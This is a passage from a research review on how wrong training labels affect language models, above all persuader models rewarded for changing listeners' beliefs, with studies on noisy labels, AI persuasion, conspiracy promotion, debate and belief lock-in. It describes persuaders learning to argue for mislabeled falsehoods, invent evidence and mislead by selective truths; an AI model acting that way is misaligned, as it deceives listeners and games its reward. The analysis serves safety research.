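*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of error more widely, replacing some of the correct labels in mathematics, science and graph puzzles with each model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept much of their improvement in mathematics and science even at 70%. Llama models got worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on the graph puzzles, which were probably rarer in its original training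 text.

When Llama was trained on mathematics, its reward was almost the same whether few or most labels were wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model was memorizing answers, and found that its written reasoning often didn't support the answer it gave. They made a small Llama model more robust by first training it on mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. Their experiments used only problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts, so it could already produce correct answers. A persuader that has never encountered the sonar survey of Lake Orrin doesn't have that advantage.

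Gupta and Joshi reconcile many of the conflicting results by separating errors like these from random ones. In one experiment they reviewed, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with about 76% with clean rewards. In mathematics, a reversed reward favors every answer except the right one, whereas a wrong label favors one particular wrong answer. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so the two are identical. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a persuader could tolerate many random label errors, but it provides no evidence about errors that follow a pattern.

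### Errors that people made in a database task

Zhu and Kang also studied labeling mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a dataset of questions in ordinary English. Each question is paired with a query in the database language SQL that should retrieve the answer. The model earns a reward of 1 when its query returns the same result as the stored one. Zhu and Kang took 600 training items from BIRD. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, with a third to settle disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

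They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original items or the corrected ones. Models trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a separate test set that other people had already corrected. A reward-correction method designed for noisy checkers did not reliably help.

This is the best direct evidence that human label errors harm reinforcement learning in large models. The test set was clean, and the damage appeared in all five models. But the experiment didn't compare human errors with random errors at the same rate, so it can't show that the human errors were harmful because models could predict them. Some of the original queries may have been useless as training examples. The error rate was also far higher than the 5% in the example of 1,000 claims, and training on a better dataset might harm a persuader much less.

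### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

Yang and colleagues propose repairing wrong labels during training. They noticed that models at first improve about equally on correctly and wrongly labeled problems, then fall behind on the wrongly labeled ones. They suggest that better reasoning learned from correct labels carries over to the mislabeled problems. If so, the correct answer to a mislabeled problem should become more common among the model's answers early in training.

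Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the majority answer to each problem in every pass through the data, along with the share of answers that agree with it. It keeps the original labels for the first few passes. After that, it replaces a label with the majority answer if two conditions hold:

- The share has been rising, as measured by the slope of a line fitted to the record.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has most often been the majority answer so far.

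For example, suppose the label is 188 but the correct answer is 212, and the share of 212 among the model's answers over five passes is 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The slope is 0.075 per pass, which is above the threshold of 0.05 that worked best in the experiments, so the label changes to 212 and training then rewards the correct answer.

The gains were positive at every error rate, but uneven. These are the average accuracies on the six mathematics tests:

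| Wrong labels | Inactive: original labels | Inactive: refined | Active: original labels | Active: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The gain for active labels falls from 5.8 points to 1.7 and then rises to 6.4 as the error rate increases. This pattern has no obvious cause, so at least some of the variation is probably chance. The averages are still good evidence that the method helps in mathematics. In the run with 50% active errors, the majority answer was correct for more than 90% of the problems the method selected.

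The method can replace a correct label with a shared misconception. Suppose the label is 212, which is correct, but the model was trained mostly on the old books. If the share of answers giving 188 rises as in the example above, both conditions hold and the method changes the label to 188. If the label was already 188, the majority answer agrees with it and the label stays the same. The later version in *DE-Venus* (2026) also requires the new answer to meet a fixed standard of reliability and to beat the existing label by a margin. A misconception could meet both requirements if the model is confident in it, since they too depend on the model's own answers.

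In their mathematical argument for the early improvement, Yang and colleagues assume that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, which is false for a model that believes the misconception. They also assume that learning from correctly labeled problems makes correct answers to the mislabeled ones more likely. That is reasonable for algebra, where one method solves many problems, but much less clear for isolated facts, because a model can infer very little about the depth of Lake Orrin from the depths of other lakes.

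Other experiments show how far a model's majority answer can be trusted. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model's most frequent answers to MATH-500 problems were mostly right and its rare ones mostly wrong. Correctness was most uncertain for answers of middling frequency. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained a model with majority answers as the only labels. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell rapidly after the labels had become less and less accurate. Training was stable when the researchers removed the wrong majority labels, but that requires knowing which labels are wrong.

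### Measuring the overlap between label errors and model errors

If shared errors are the most dangerous, a trainer would want to know how much the label errors overlap with the model's own. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, measured this for a model that answers questions about images. Their measure is

$$\delta = P(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{model wrong}) - P(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{model right})$$

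where "model" means the model before the additional training. A value of zero means that wrong labels are equally common whether the model is right or wrong. A positive value means that they are concentrated on questions the model already gets wrong, where it most needs a correct label.

$\delta$ was between +22 and +79 percentage points for methods that reward a model according to its own majority answers or its own judgments. SIMIT, the researchers' own method, has the model make up a similar question and its answer, then create an image to fit them, so the label doesn't depend on solving the original question. Its $\delta$ was −6.5 points, and 12% of its labels were wrong, compared with 33% to 38% for the other methods. Claude Sonnet 5, another AI model, judged which labels were wrong, so the figures leave out any wrong labels that it accepted as correct.

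The overlap was large in one of their datasets, where the model often called a question "unanswerable" even though the image contained the answer. Majority voting made "unanswerable" the label in 99.2% of training steps. Most steps had no effect because all the answers agreed, but 79.3% of the steps that did have an effect reinforced "unanswerable".

In the example of 1,000 claims, 20 lakes are mislabeled and 30 other labels are random errors. Suppose that before training, the model is wrong about 100 claims, including all 20 lakes and three of the claims with random errors. Labels are then wrong for 23% of the claims the model gets wrong and 3% of those it gets right, so $\delta$ is +20 points. With only the random errors, $\delta$ would be zero.

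However, $\delta$ can be low even when a model has a strong incentive to track labels, because the measure detects only label errors that the model already believes and misses those it can predict without believing. If the model knows the correct depth of all 20 lakes, the wrong labels are all on claims it gets right. If it also gets 100 other claims wrong, $\delta$ falls to about −2 points. The model may still know what the old books say and give their figures often enough for training to reinforce them.

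### From reference answers to persuasive messages

None of these experiments rewarded a model for changing a listener's belief. They measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics and database queries, and the wrong labels were usually the model's own mistakes rather than widely shared opinions. A loss of accuracy also doesn't show that a model has learned to defer to a consensus. Zhu and Kang's models wrote shorter answers after training on wrong labels, so they may have become worse at reasoning instead.

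The update would also work differently for a persuader. When the reward is the change in a listener's belief, it can take many values, so messages on the same side of a claim can earn different amounts. Suppose the claim that Lake Orrin is more than 200 meters deep is labeled "false", and all eight messages in a group argue that it is true. Four raise the listener's belief by 0.1 and four raise it by 0.3. Their rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, and the average is −0.2, so the weaker messages have an advantage of +1 and the stronger ones have an advantage of −1.

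In mathematics, the model learns nothing from a group in which no answer matches the label. In persuasion, training would make the model worse at arguing for the truth before it had ever argued for the wrong side. If one message in a later group argued for the wrong side and lowered the listener's belief in the truth, it would earn the highest reward in that group.

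## Does persuasive skill spread label errors further?

A label-tracking model that only answered questions would give the old depth of Lake Orrin, but a label-tracking persuader would also offer reasons and answer objections. The same wrong label would therefore probably change more minds. The persuader might also produce further errors, since it may have to invent evidence for the false claim.

The same skill is also useful on correctly labeled claims, which are the large majority in most datasets. In the example of 1,000 claims, the label-tracker argues for the truth on 980 and for a wrong depth on 20. If it moves each listener by 0.3, beliefs move by a total of 294 toward the truth and 6 away from it. Doubling its skill would double both numbers. The ratio of harm to benefit changes only if false claims are harder or easier to argue for than true ones.

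Nobody appears to have trained a persuader on mislabeled facts and then measured what people believed. In the closest experiments, researchers chose which side the model argued for, let it defend its own answer, or used questions with no right answer. Any conclusion about a persuader rewarded for a mislabeled claim is therefore an inference from these experiments.

### What a conversation adds to a wrong answer

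Jones and colleagues found that a language model persuaded people substantially more when they discussed a question with it than when they only read a line stating its answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the difference on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points relative to a control group, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

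Hackenburg and colleagues used one training method that is close to a reward for belief change. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuader wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. This raised the persuasiveness of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, but added only about 0.6 points for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. Across all the comparisons, training after the initial learning from text raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Prompting the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by 27% compared with only asking it to be as persuasive as possible.

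The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims from these conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy fell in the conditions where persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

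The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive the AI was, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. False claims don't seem to have added to the effect by being false. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. In the conditions chosen for maximum persuasion, the AI made an estimated 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, nearly seven of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate.

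A persuader rewarded for belief change has a reason to make many claims. The label covers only the main claim, so even a correct label doesn't keep the supporting claims accurate. If the label for Lake Orrin's depth is wrong, listeners may come away believing the wrong depth and several invented details about how surveyors measured it.

The 707 positions were political opinions, most of which have no recorded truth value, so the experiments can't show whether true positions are easier to defend. The accuracy ratings came from a language model that searched the web. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84), but both would probably have rated "188 meters" as accurate.

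### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, compared arguing for conspiracy theories with arguing against them. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, with the side assigned at random. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of the model with nearly all safeguards removed. They used the standard version in the second, and in the third they instructed the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

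| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief change when arguing against | Belief change when arguing for | Average accuracy of claims (against / for) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | −12.1 | +13.7 | 79 / 70 |
| Standard | 814 | −12.9 | +11.9 | 89 / 77 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | −11.2 | +4.8 | 91 / 90 |

In the first two experiments, the model was on average about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and the standard safeguards made little difference. But refutation produced large changes more often in the first experiment, where it shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 8% for promotion.

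The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect of promotion by more than half and left refutation about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't really try. It often started out in favor of the theory, then cited accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Even when it argued for the theory throughout, it was less persuasive than when it argued against one.

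This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to mislabeled claims. An instruction to be accurate can only rule out statements that the model can identify as false. If the model learned the depth of Lake Orrin from the old books, it would report 188 meters even when instructed to be accurate. If it has learned about the sonar survey, it could still mislead by choosing among true statements, such as that every major reference book gives 188. Costello and colleagues found signs of this tactic, which researchers call paltering. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points.

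Published sources also reject most well-known conspiracy theories, so a model that sticks to well-supported facts will find more material against them. For a mislabeled claim like the one about Lake Orrin, the published sources support the wrong label. Some of the truth's advantage in the third experiment may therefore have come from agreeing with the consensus, and that advantage would help a persuader defend a wrong label. Testing conspiracy theories that turned out to be true would help to separate the effect of truth from the effect of consensus.

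Participants in the first two experiments also rated the promoting version's arguments as stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more than it did after a refutation (by 0.51 compared with 0.37 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment). But their new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below its starting level after a second conversation corrected the false claims. However, this correction came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them. With a mislabeled claim, somebody would first have to discover that the label was wrong.

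### Whether false claims are harder to defend

Researchers who study AI debate have tested a related assumption, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The best-known supporting result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debates resembled those of Michael and colleagues, with judges who hadn't read the story, but all the debaters were language models. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argued for an answer that was right half the time. Human judges were correct 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancy. Language model judges were correct 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancy.

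To make the advocates more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had each model write up to 32 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince the judge. In debates, this improved the judges' accuracy because the models became relatively better at defending correct answers. In consultancy, however, advocates of wrong answers gained more than advocates of right ones, and the judges' accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that earlier training for honesty had left the models poor at defending wrong answers, with more room to improve at it.

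A persuader with no opponent is much closer to the consultant than to the debater. If the result carries over, persuasion training might improve a model's defense of wrong labels faster than its defense of right ones. However, the experiment only selected among arguments and did not train the advocates' weights. The models were also from 2023, and newer ones may start out better at defending either side.

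The debates had another safeguard that would fail at Lake Orrin. A program marked each quotation from the story as verified if it matched the text. When the researchers removed the quotations, judges became less accurate, because a model defending a wrong answer could make up events. A verified quotation is good evidence of what happened in the story, but at Lake Orrin it would only prove that the old reference book gives the figure as 188 meters.

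The newer paper *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models argue better for the side they favor. It used 145 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and first asked four models several times, in different words, which side they favored. All four were more persuasive when they argued for that side, both in debates and as lone advocates. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told which side the model that wrote them favored, it rated the arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant.

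If the first result applies to facts, a persuader that has learned the old figure would argue for it with its full skill. One that has learned the correct depth but argues for the label would be somewhat less convincing, which would slow the spread of the error a little. This effect could fade during training, since the prosecutors trained by Wei and colleagues increasingly mistook their own fabrications for evidence.

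However, the result has a simpler explanation. The judge was a language model that chose the same side in about 78% to 86% of repeated trials of a question, whoever was arguing. If the judge and the advocates had learned similar moral views, an advocate arguing for its own view would often have been defending the side the judge already preferred. The experiment would then have measured agreement with the judge at least as much as conviction.

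In the debate and conspiracy experiments, researchers often made a model defend a particular side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead let a strong model solve a programming problem or logic puzzle and defend its own solution to a weaker judge. This better matches a persuader that shares the error in its labels, since the advocate probably thinks it is right. When judges read only the advocate's side, 56% to 96% of their errors across five pairs of models came from accepting wrong solutions, although most of the solutions they saw were correct.

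On the logic puzzles, reading the strong model's one-sided defense made both judges more accurate overall but also more likely to accept a wrong answer. When one judge saw only the solution, it wrongly accepted 16.0% of all the puzzles and wrongly rejected 21.0%. After it also read the defense, it wrongly accepted 27.7% and wrongly rejected 2.5%. For a second judge, wrong acceptances rose from 13.3% to 18.3% and wrong rejections fell from 10.8% to 0.8%. These figures are rough because there were only about 120 logic puzzles, and the defense made much less difference on programming problems. An independent critic reduced wrong acceptances in three of the five pairs.

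This also matters for training, because trainers often use a language model as the listener, as ToMAP does. If that listener readily accepts a well-argued wrong claim, the persuader will easily get its reward for the wrong label.

Human listeners offer little more protection against false answers. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model argued against each of 123 students on the question where the student had been least confident. It persuaded them 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance.

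### Why a truth advantage does not remove the incentive

Suppose that true claims do turn out to be easier to defend. This would limit how far a wrong label spreads, but a persuader would still earn more by arguing for it. If the label is wrong, a message that moves the listener toward the truth by $\Delta_T$ earns $-\Delta_T$, and one that moves the listener toward the false answer by $\Delta_F$ earns $+\Delta_F$. The gain from switching to the false side is

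$$\Delta_F - (-\Delta_T) = \Delta_F + \Delta_T$$

The more convincing the truth is, the more a persuader loses by arguing for it.

In the example of 1,000 claims, the label-tracker's lead of 12 in total reward comes entirely from the 20 mislabeled lakes, at 0.6 per lake. If false claims moved listeners by only 0.12, roughly the reduction that the accuracy instruction caused in the conspiracy experiments, the lead would be $20 \times 0.42 = 8.4$. Even if nobody believed the false depths, the label-tracker would still lead by 6, because it would avoid the penalty for convincing people of the true ones.

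The harm to listeners shrinks faster than the incentive. With $\Delta_F = 0.12$, the label-tracker's false depths move beliefs away from the truth by a total of 2.4 instead of 6. With $\Delta_F = 0$, nobody is misled, but the persuader has learned to stop correcting a popular error, which developers would miss if they checked only for new false beliefs.

### When persuaded people become labelers

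Persuasion could also change the labels. Someone persuaded of a false claim may later label data, write a reference page or answer a survey, and the next persuasive model may learn from the result.

A hypothetical case shows how this could compound. Suppose 60% of the people from whom a trainer recruits labelers believe a false claim, and one of them, chosen at random, provides the label. The persuader does best to argue for the claim. If each round of persuasion converts 20% of those who still disagree, and nobody changes back, the share of believers after $t$ rounds is

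$$x_t = 1 - 0.4 \times 0.8^t$$

Since the label is "true" with probability $x_t$, the expected reward for raising a listener's belief by 0.3 is $(2x_t - 1) \times 0.3$.

| Rounds of persuasion | Share who believe the false claim | Expected reward for arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.18 |

After three rounds, the reward for arguing for the false claim has nearly tripled, although no new evidence has appeared. A majority vote would not help. With eleven independent labelers, its chance of being right would fall from about 25% to about 1% over the same three rounds.

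The loop strengthens whichever side has the majority, and that side is often right. If only 40% had believed the false claim at the start, the persuader would have argued against it. At the same conversion rate, the share of believers would have fallen to 32%, 26% and then 20%. The danger therefore lies mainly in false claims that a majority already believes.

The assumption that nobody changes back is also too pessimistic. Let $v$ be the share of believers who learn the truth in each round. If the persuader keeps arguing for the claim, the share of believers settles at

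$$x^* = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + v}$$

With $v = 0.05$, that is 80%. If $v$ is above 0.2, the share of believers eventually drops below half, and the persuader then starts spreading the truth instead.

The assumption that 20% of dissenters convert each round is arbitrary. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments measured shifts on an opinion scale, so they don't give a conversion rate, but they suggest much of the effect fades. If only 40% of the new believers still believed the claim by the next round of labeling, the three rounds would end at about 69% instead of 80%. The researchers also doubt that many people outside a paid study would choose to have long, information-heavy political conversations with an AI.

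### Evidence for such loops

The most direct study is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). In its mathematical model, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake, with random error. An AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. People update on the report as if it were independent evidence, but it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI system then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

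Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the AI system gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI system's. Old evidence returns to the AI system multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, the returning evidence fades and beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the new measurements never correct the early errors. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

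The result depends on nobody noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large population won't necessarily cross the threshold. The theorem also guarantees only that beliefs won't settle on exactly the right value, and they might miss it by very little. But the initial errors in this model are random, and a population that starts with a shared wrong figure could be much further off.

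*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also describes a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized their own opinions. After 200 rounds on one of the topics, their opinions had become very similar. The topics were disputed opinions, and no people took part. The paper also examines WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after some new model versions came out, and the drop lasted. In other cases the range increased over time. This is some evidence that models influence what people write, but a narrower range of concepts doesn't show that people hold false beliefs, and other things may have changed with a new version, including who was using it.

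Other work describes parts of the loop. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how a person can grow more confident in a hypothesis without learning anything about reality, by treating examples chosen to fit it as a fair sample. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), a simulated user trusts an assistant that closely matches them and consults it more often, which holds them to old preferences. That model concerns values, but trust could strengthen a shared factual error in the same way, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that a misleading persuader can gain trust.

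No published study appears to follow the whole path from a wrong label through a persuader and its listeners to the next set of labels. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) likewise states that the loop in which AI-influenced human behavior becomes training data is unstudied. It adds that removing AI-written text from a dataset wouldn't solve the problem. A person who learned the old depth of Lake Orrin from a persuader would write it down in their own words, and a filter would correctly classify the text as human.

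### What breaks a loop

Feedback from outside the loop has the best experimental support. Jones and colleagues paired some participants with a model that always argued for the wrong answer, then told them the right answer after each conversation. In the first experiment, the model's success rate when it disagreed with a participant fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed consistently wrong models 21% of the time and consistently right ones 67%. People who received no feedback showed no such preference.

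Feedback did not fully protect participants. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, which was about a question they were unsure of, the consistently wrong model still persuaded 61% of them. They knew by then that it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. People who are unsure of their own answer are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

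For most claims about the world, people would get feedback by looking up the answer. A student who checked the depth of Lake Orrin in the old reference book would conclude that the persuader had been right and would trust it more next time. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from people as forces against lock-in, and say their strength is an open question. In the Lake Orrin example, either would break the loop only if it drew on something like the sonar survey instead of the old books.

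## Can a model's answers show whether it tracks labels or truth?

A developer who suspects that a persuader tracks its labels instead of the truth would normally check which side it argues for on claims it hasn't seen in training. This test can't distinguish the two if the labels on the new claims came from the same labelers and books, because the test then contains the same errors as the training data.

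### Errors that the test shares with the training data

On a true-or-false claim, an answer matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, $u$ the share of claims the model gets wrong, and $o$ the share where the model and the label are both wrong. The test score is then

$$\text{score} = 1 - e - u + 2o$$

The developer can't work out the model's real accuracy, $1-u$, from the score alone. In the example of 1,000 claims, $e$ is 5%, so the perfect truth-tracker scores 95%. A label-tracker that gets all twenty lakes wrong and makes twenty ordinary mistakes elsewhere also scores 95%, since $u$ is 4% and $o$ is 2%.

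Cook and Klawa (2025) showed in *The Achilles' Heel of AI* that image-recognition models can score well by matching wrong labels. They added the same artificial errors to the training labels and the validation labels, which developers use to check a model during training. Validation accuracy stayed high even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. They describe the experiment only briefly and don't explain how they chose which labels to corrupt, so the 25% figure is an illustration, not a general threshold. They also cite a 2021 finding by Northcutt and colleagues that larger models often looked more accurate than smaller ones because the larger ones had learned to reproduce systematic flaws in the labels.

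The obvious remedy is to re-check some of the test labels carefully. A random sample is an inefficient way to do this, because only the twenty lakes separate the two kinds of persuader. An audit of 100 of the 1,000 claims finds two of them on average, and the chance that it finds none is

$$\binom{980}{100} \Big/ \binom{1000}{100} \approx 0.12$$

Even in an average audit, the developer would be comparing 100 right answers with 98, and a couple of ordinary mistakes would hide that difference. The developer would need about 140 checks to have a 95% chance of finding even one lake.

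The same 100 checks are much more useful if the developer has recorded where each label came from. Suppose the claims come from 50 sources with 20 claims each, and one source is the old survey. Checking two claims from every source is then certain to include two of the survey's claims about lakes. Both labels would be wrong, which is a good reason to re-check the survey's other 18.

### Correcting the labels

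After someone corrects a group of labels, the developer can rescore the model's old answers. Suppose an expert corrects the twenty lakes but not the thirty random errors. The truth-tracker's score rises from 95% to 97%, and the label-tracker's falls from 97% to 95%.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested systems on choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They kept each system's answers to 4,861 items fixed and scored them against three sets of labels: the original ones, a 2022 revision, and their own further correction. To make that correction, they used models to pick out 363 suspicious items, which three lexicographers then judged independently. They changed a label when at least two of the lexicographers agreed on a different sense. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", for example, the earlier label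 for "study" was the research itself, and the lexicographers decided that the word meant the written report. The researchers changed 211 labels and dropped another 56 items that had no agreed answer.

| System | Score on original labels | Score on 2022 revision | Score on latest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
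| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

The first three are general language models, and the others are specialized systems trained for this task. With the latest correction, GPT-5.5 gained 190 items and lost 5. It had therefore matched only 5 of the 211 labels that the lexicographers overturned, while ConSeC had matched 79 of them, or 37%. SANDWiCH is the only system whose score fell at both steps. It scored highest on the original labels but finished about ten points behind GPT-5.5, as we would expect of a system that had learned some of the labelers' habits. But its score fell only 1.4 points in total, so those habits can't have been much of what it learned.

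GPT-5.5's result is inflated by how the researchers chose the items. An item went to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its label, so an error that GPT-5.5 shared with the labels would probably never have reached them. Claude Fable 5 is a fairer test because Anthropic released it after the selection. It gained 177 items and lost 17. But different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes, so its score may be somewhat inflated too. On the hard items, the models agreed with one another much more often than with the lexicographers. For example, all three took "negotiation" in one item to mean the talks, while the lexicographers unanimously chose another sense.

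Some of the corrections are also matters of convention. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items. When the researchers merged closely related senses, the last correction raised GPT-5.5's score by 1.3 points instead of 3.8.

Testing a persuader requires one more control, because on a true-or-false claim, every mistake about a mislabeled claim matches the label. A model that knows little about lakes will therefore agree with some wrong labels by chance. If it gets one in five correctly labeled lake claims wrong, we should expect about four mistakes on the twenty mislabeled ones. Only a much higher number, such as eighteen, would suggest that it tracks labels. The model's answers before persuasion training also matter. If it said 188 meters all along, it may have learned the figure from old books. If it switched from 212 to 188 during training, it probably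 learned the figure from the reward.

### Planting a group of errors

An experimenter can create label errors instead of waiting for corrections. The experimenter starts with correctly labeled claims that the model already answers correctly, then picks a recognizable group, such as forty lakes from one survey. Twenty of the lakes get wrong labels in training, and the other twenty are held out. A second model trains on the same number of wrong labels scattered at random. The experimenter then asks both models about the held-out lakes and about a different subject where a popular figure is wrong, such as the lengths of some rivers.

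| What the model has learned | Unseen lakes | Rivers |
|---|---|---|
| To track the truth, ignoring the wrong labels | True depth | True length |
| The twenty wrong labels by heart | True depth | True length |
| An exception for the old survey | Old depth | True length |
| To predict labels in general | Old depth | Popular length |

The first two rows of the table are identical, but the model's answers on the twenty training lakes would show whether it had memorized their labels.

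Even with more data, the test can't show why a model gives the old depth for an unseen lake. The model may have learned that the labelers use an old book, or it may have come to treat the lakes as shallow. Its answers are the same in both cases, and one purpose of truth probes is to distinguish them. Planted errors can also be easier to learn than real ones, because a rule such as "every lake in this survey is wrong" is simpler than the mistakes a tired or badly informed labeler would make.

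Burns and colleagues had already tried parts of this test when they flipped the labels on the longest prompts and found that student models began to copy the flipped labels. However, they grouped questions by form, not by what people believe about the subject. Philippov and colleagues came closer to a realistic version by removing a pattern from the training data instead of planting one. They had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 examples in SemCor, a standard training set for word senses, and it disagreed with 21.3% of the human labels. They then retrained three specialized systems, changing only the labels.

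The human labels had apparently favored the first sense listed in the dictionary too often. That sense accounted for 73.7% of the old labels and 68.1% of the new ones. The retrained systems were 11.7 to 17.6 points more accurate than before on test items where a different sense was correct, and 0.5 to 3.3 points less accurate where the first sense was correct. People had labeled these test items long before GPT-5.5 existed, and the relabeling didn't include them. This is good evidence that the systems had learned from their labels to favor the first sense and did so on new sentences. It's less clear how much of this preference was error, because the researchers didn't verify the 21.3% and GPT-5.5 has biases of its own. The systems were also far smaller than a current language model. The planted-error test is still only a proposal for a persuader trained on facts.

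### Labels from before a consensus changed

Doctors once recommended treatments that later trials contradicted, and a trainer could use these real errors to test a model. The trainer would build a dataset from the medical verdicts of, say, 2001, leave out some of the claims that were later overturned, and train a present-day model on the rest. The trainer would then ask the model about the omitted claims. If the model gave the modern verdict before training and gives the 2001 verdict afterward, it has learned to answer as the old labelers did. A model that tracks truth would keep the modern verdict.

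In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight language models on the same kind of claim without any extra training. They collected conclusions from Cochrane reviews, which combine the best available trials on a medical question, and found 512 questions on which a later review had changed the verdict. In 2011, for instance, reviewers called for better studies of long-term antibiotics against repeated urinary infections in children, while the 2019 update found that the antibiotics may help a little. The models had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Six of the eight scored higher when graded against the outdated verdicts than against the latest ones.

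That is only limited evidence of attachment to an old consensus, because the margins were small. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, and choosing among the three options at random would give it 33% of the time. The outdated verdict was also most often "not enough information", which a model might choose simply because it was uncertain. The models' explanations are better evidence, because Vladika and colleagues found that they often cited old reviews. Older reviews were also more common in the training text of OLMo 2, the only model whose training text was open to inspection.

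Newer evidence points the other way. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models answered questions about current medical guidelines and about what the guidelines had said in earlier years. They were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the historical questions as on the current ones. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one set of questions named a year and the other didn't. But the second result is a problem for the test, because a model that largely can't reproduce what doctors thought in 2001 can't easily generalize from a few of their verdicts to the rest. It might keep giving the modern answer only because it can't produce the old one. The experimenter should first check that the model can state the old view when asked for it. Some models can give outdated answers without being asked for them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large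 Language Models?* (2026) includes an example in which a small OLMo model answers confidently without accounting for later corrections or retractions.

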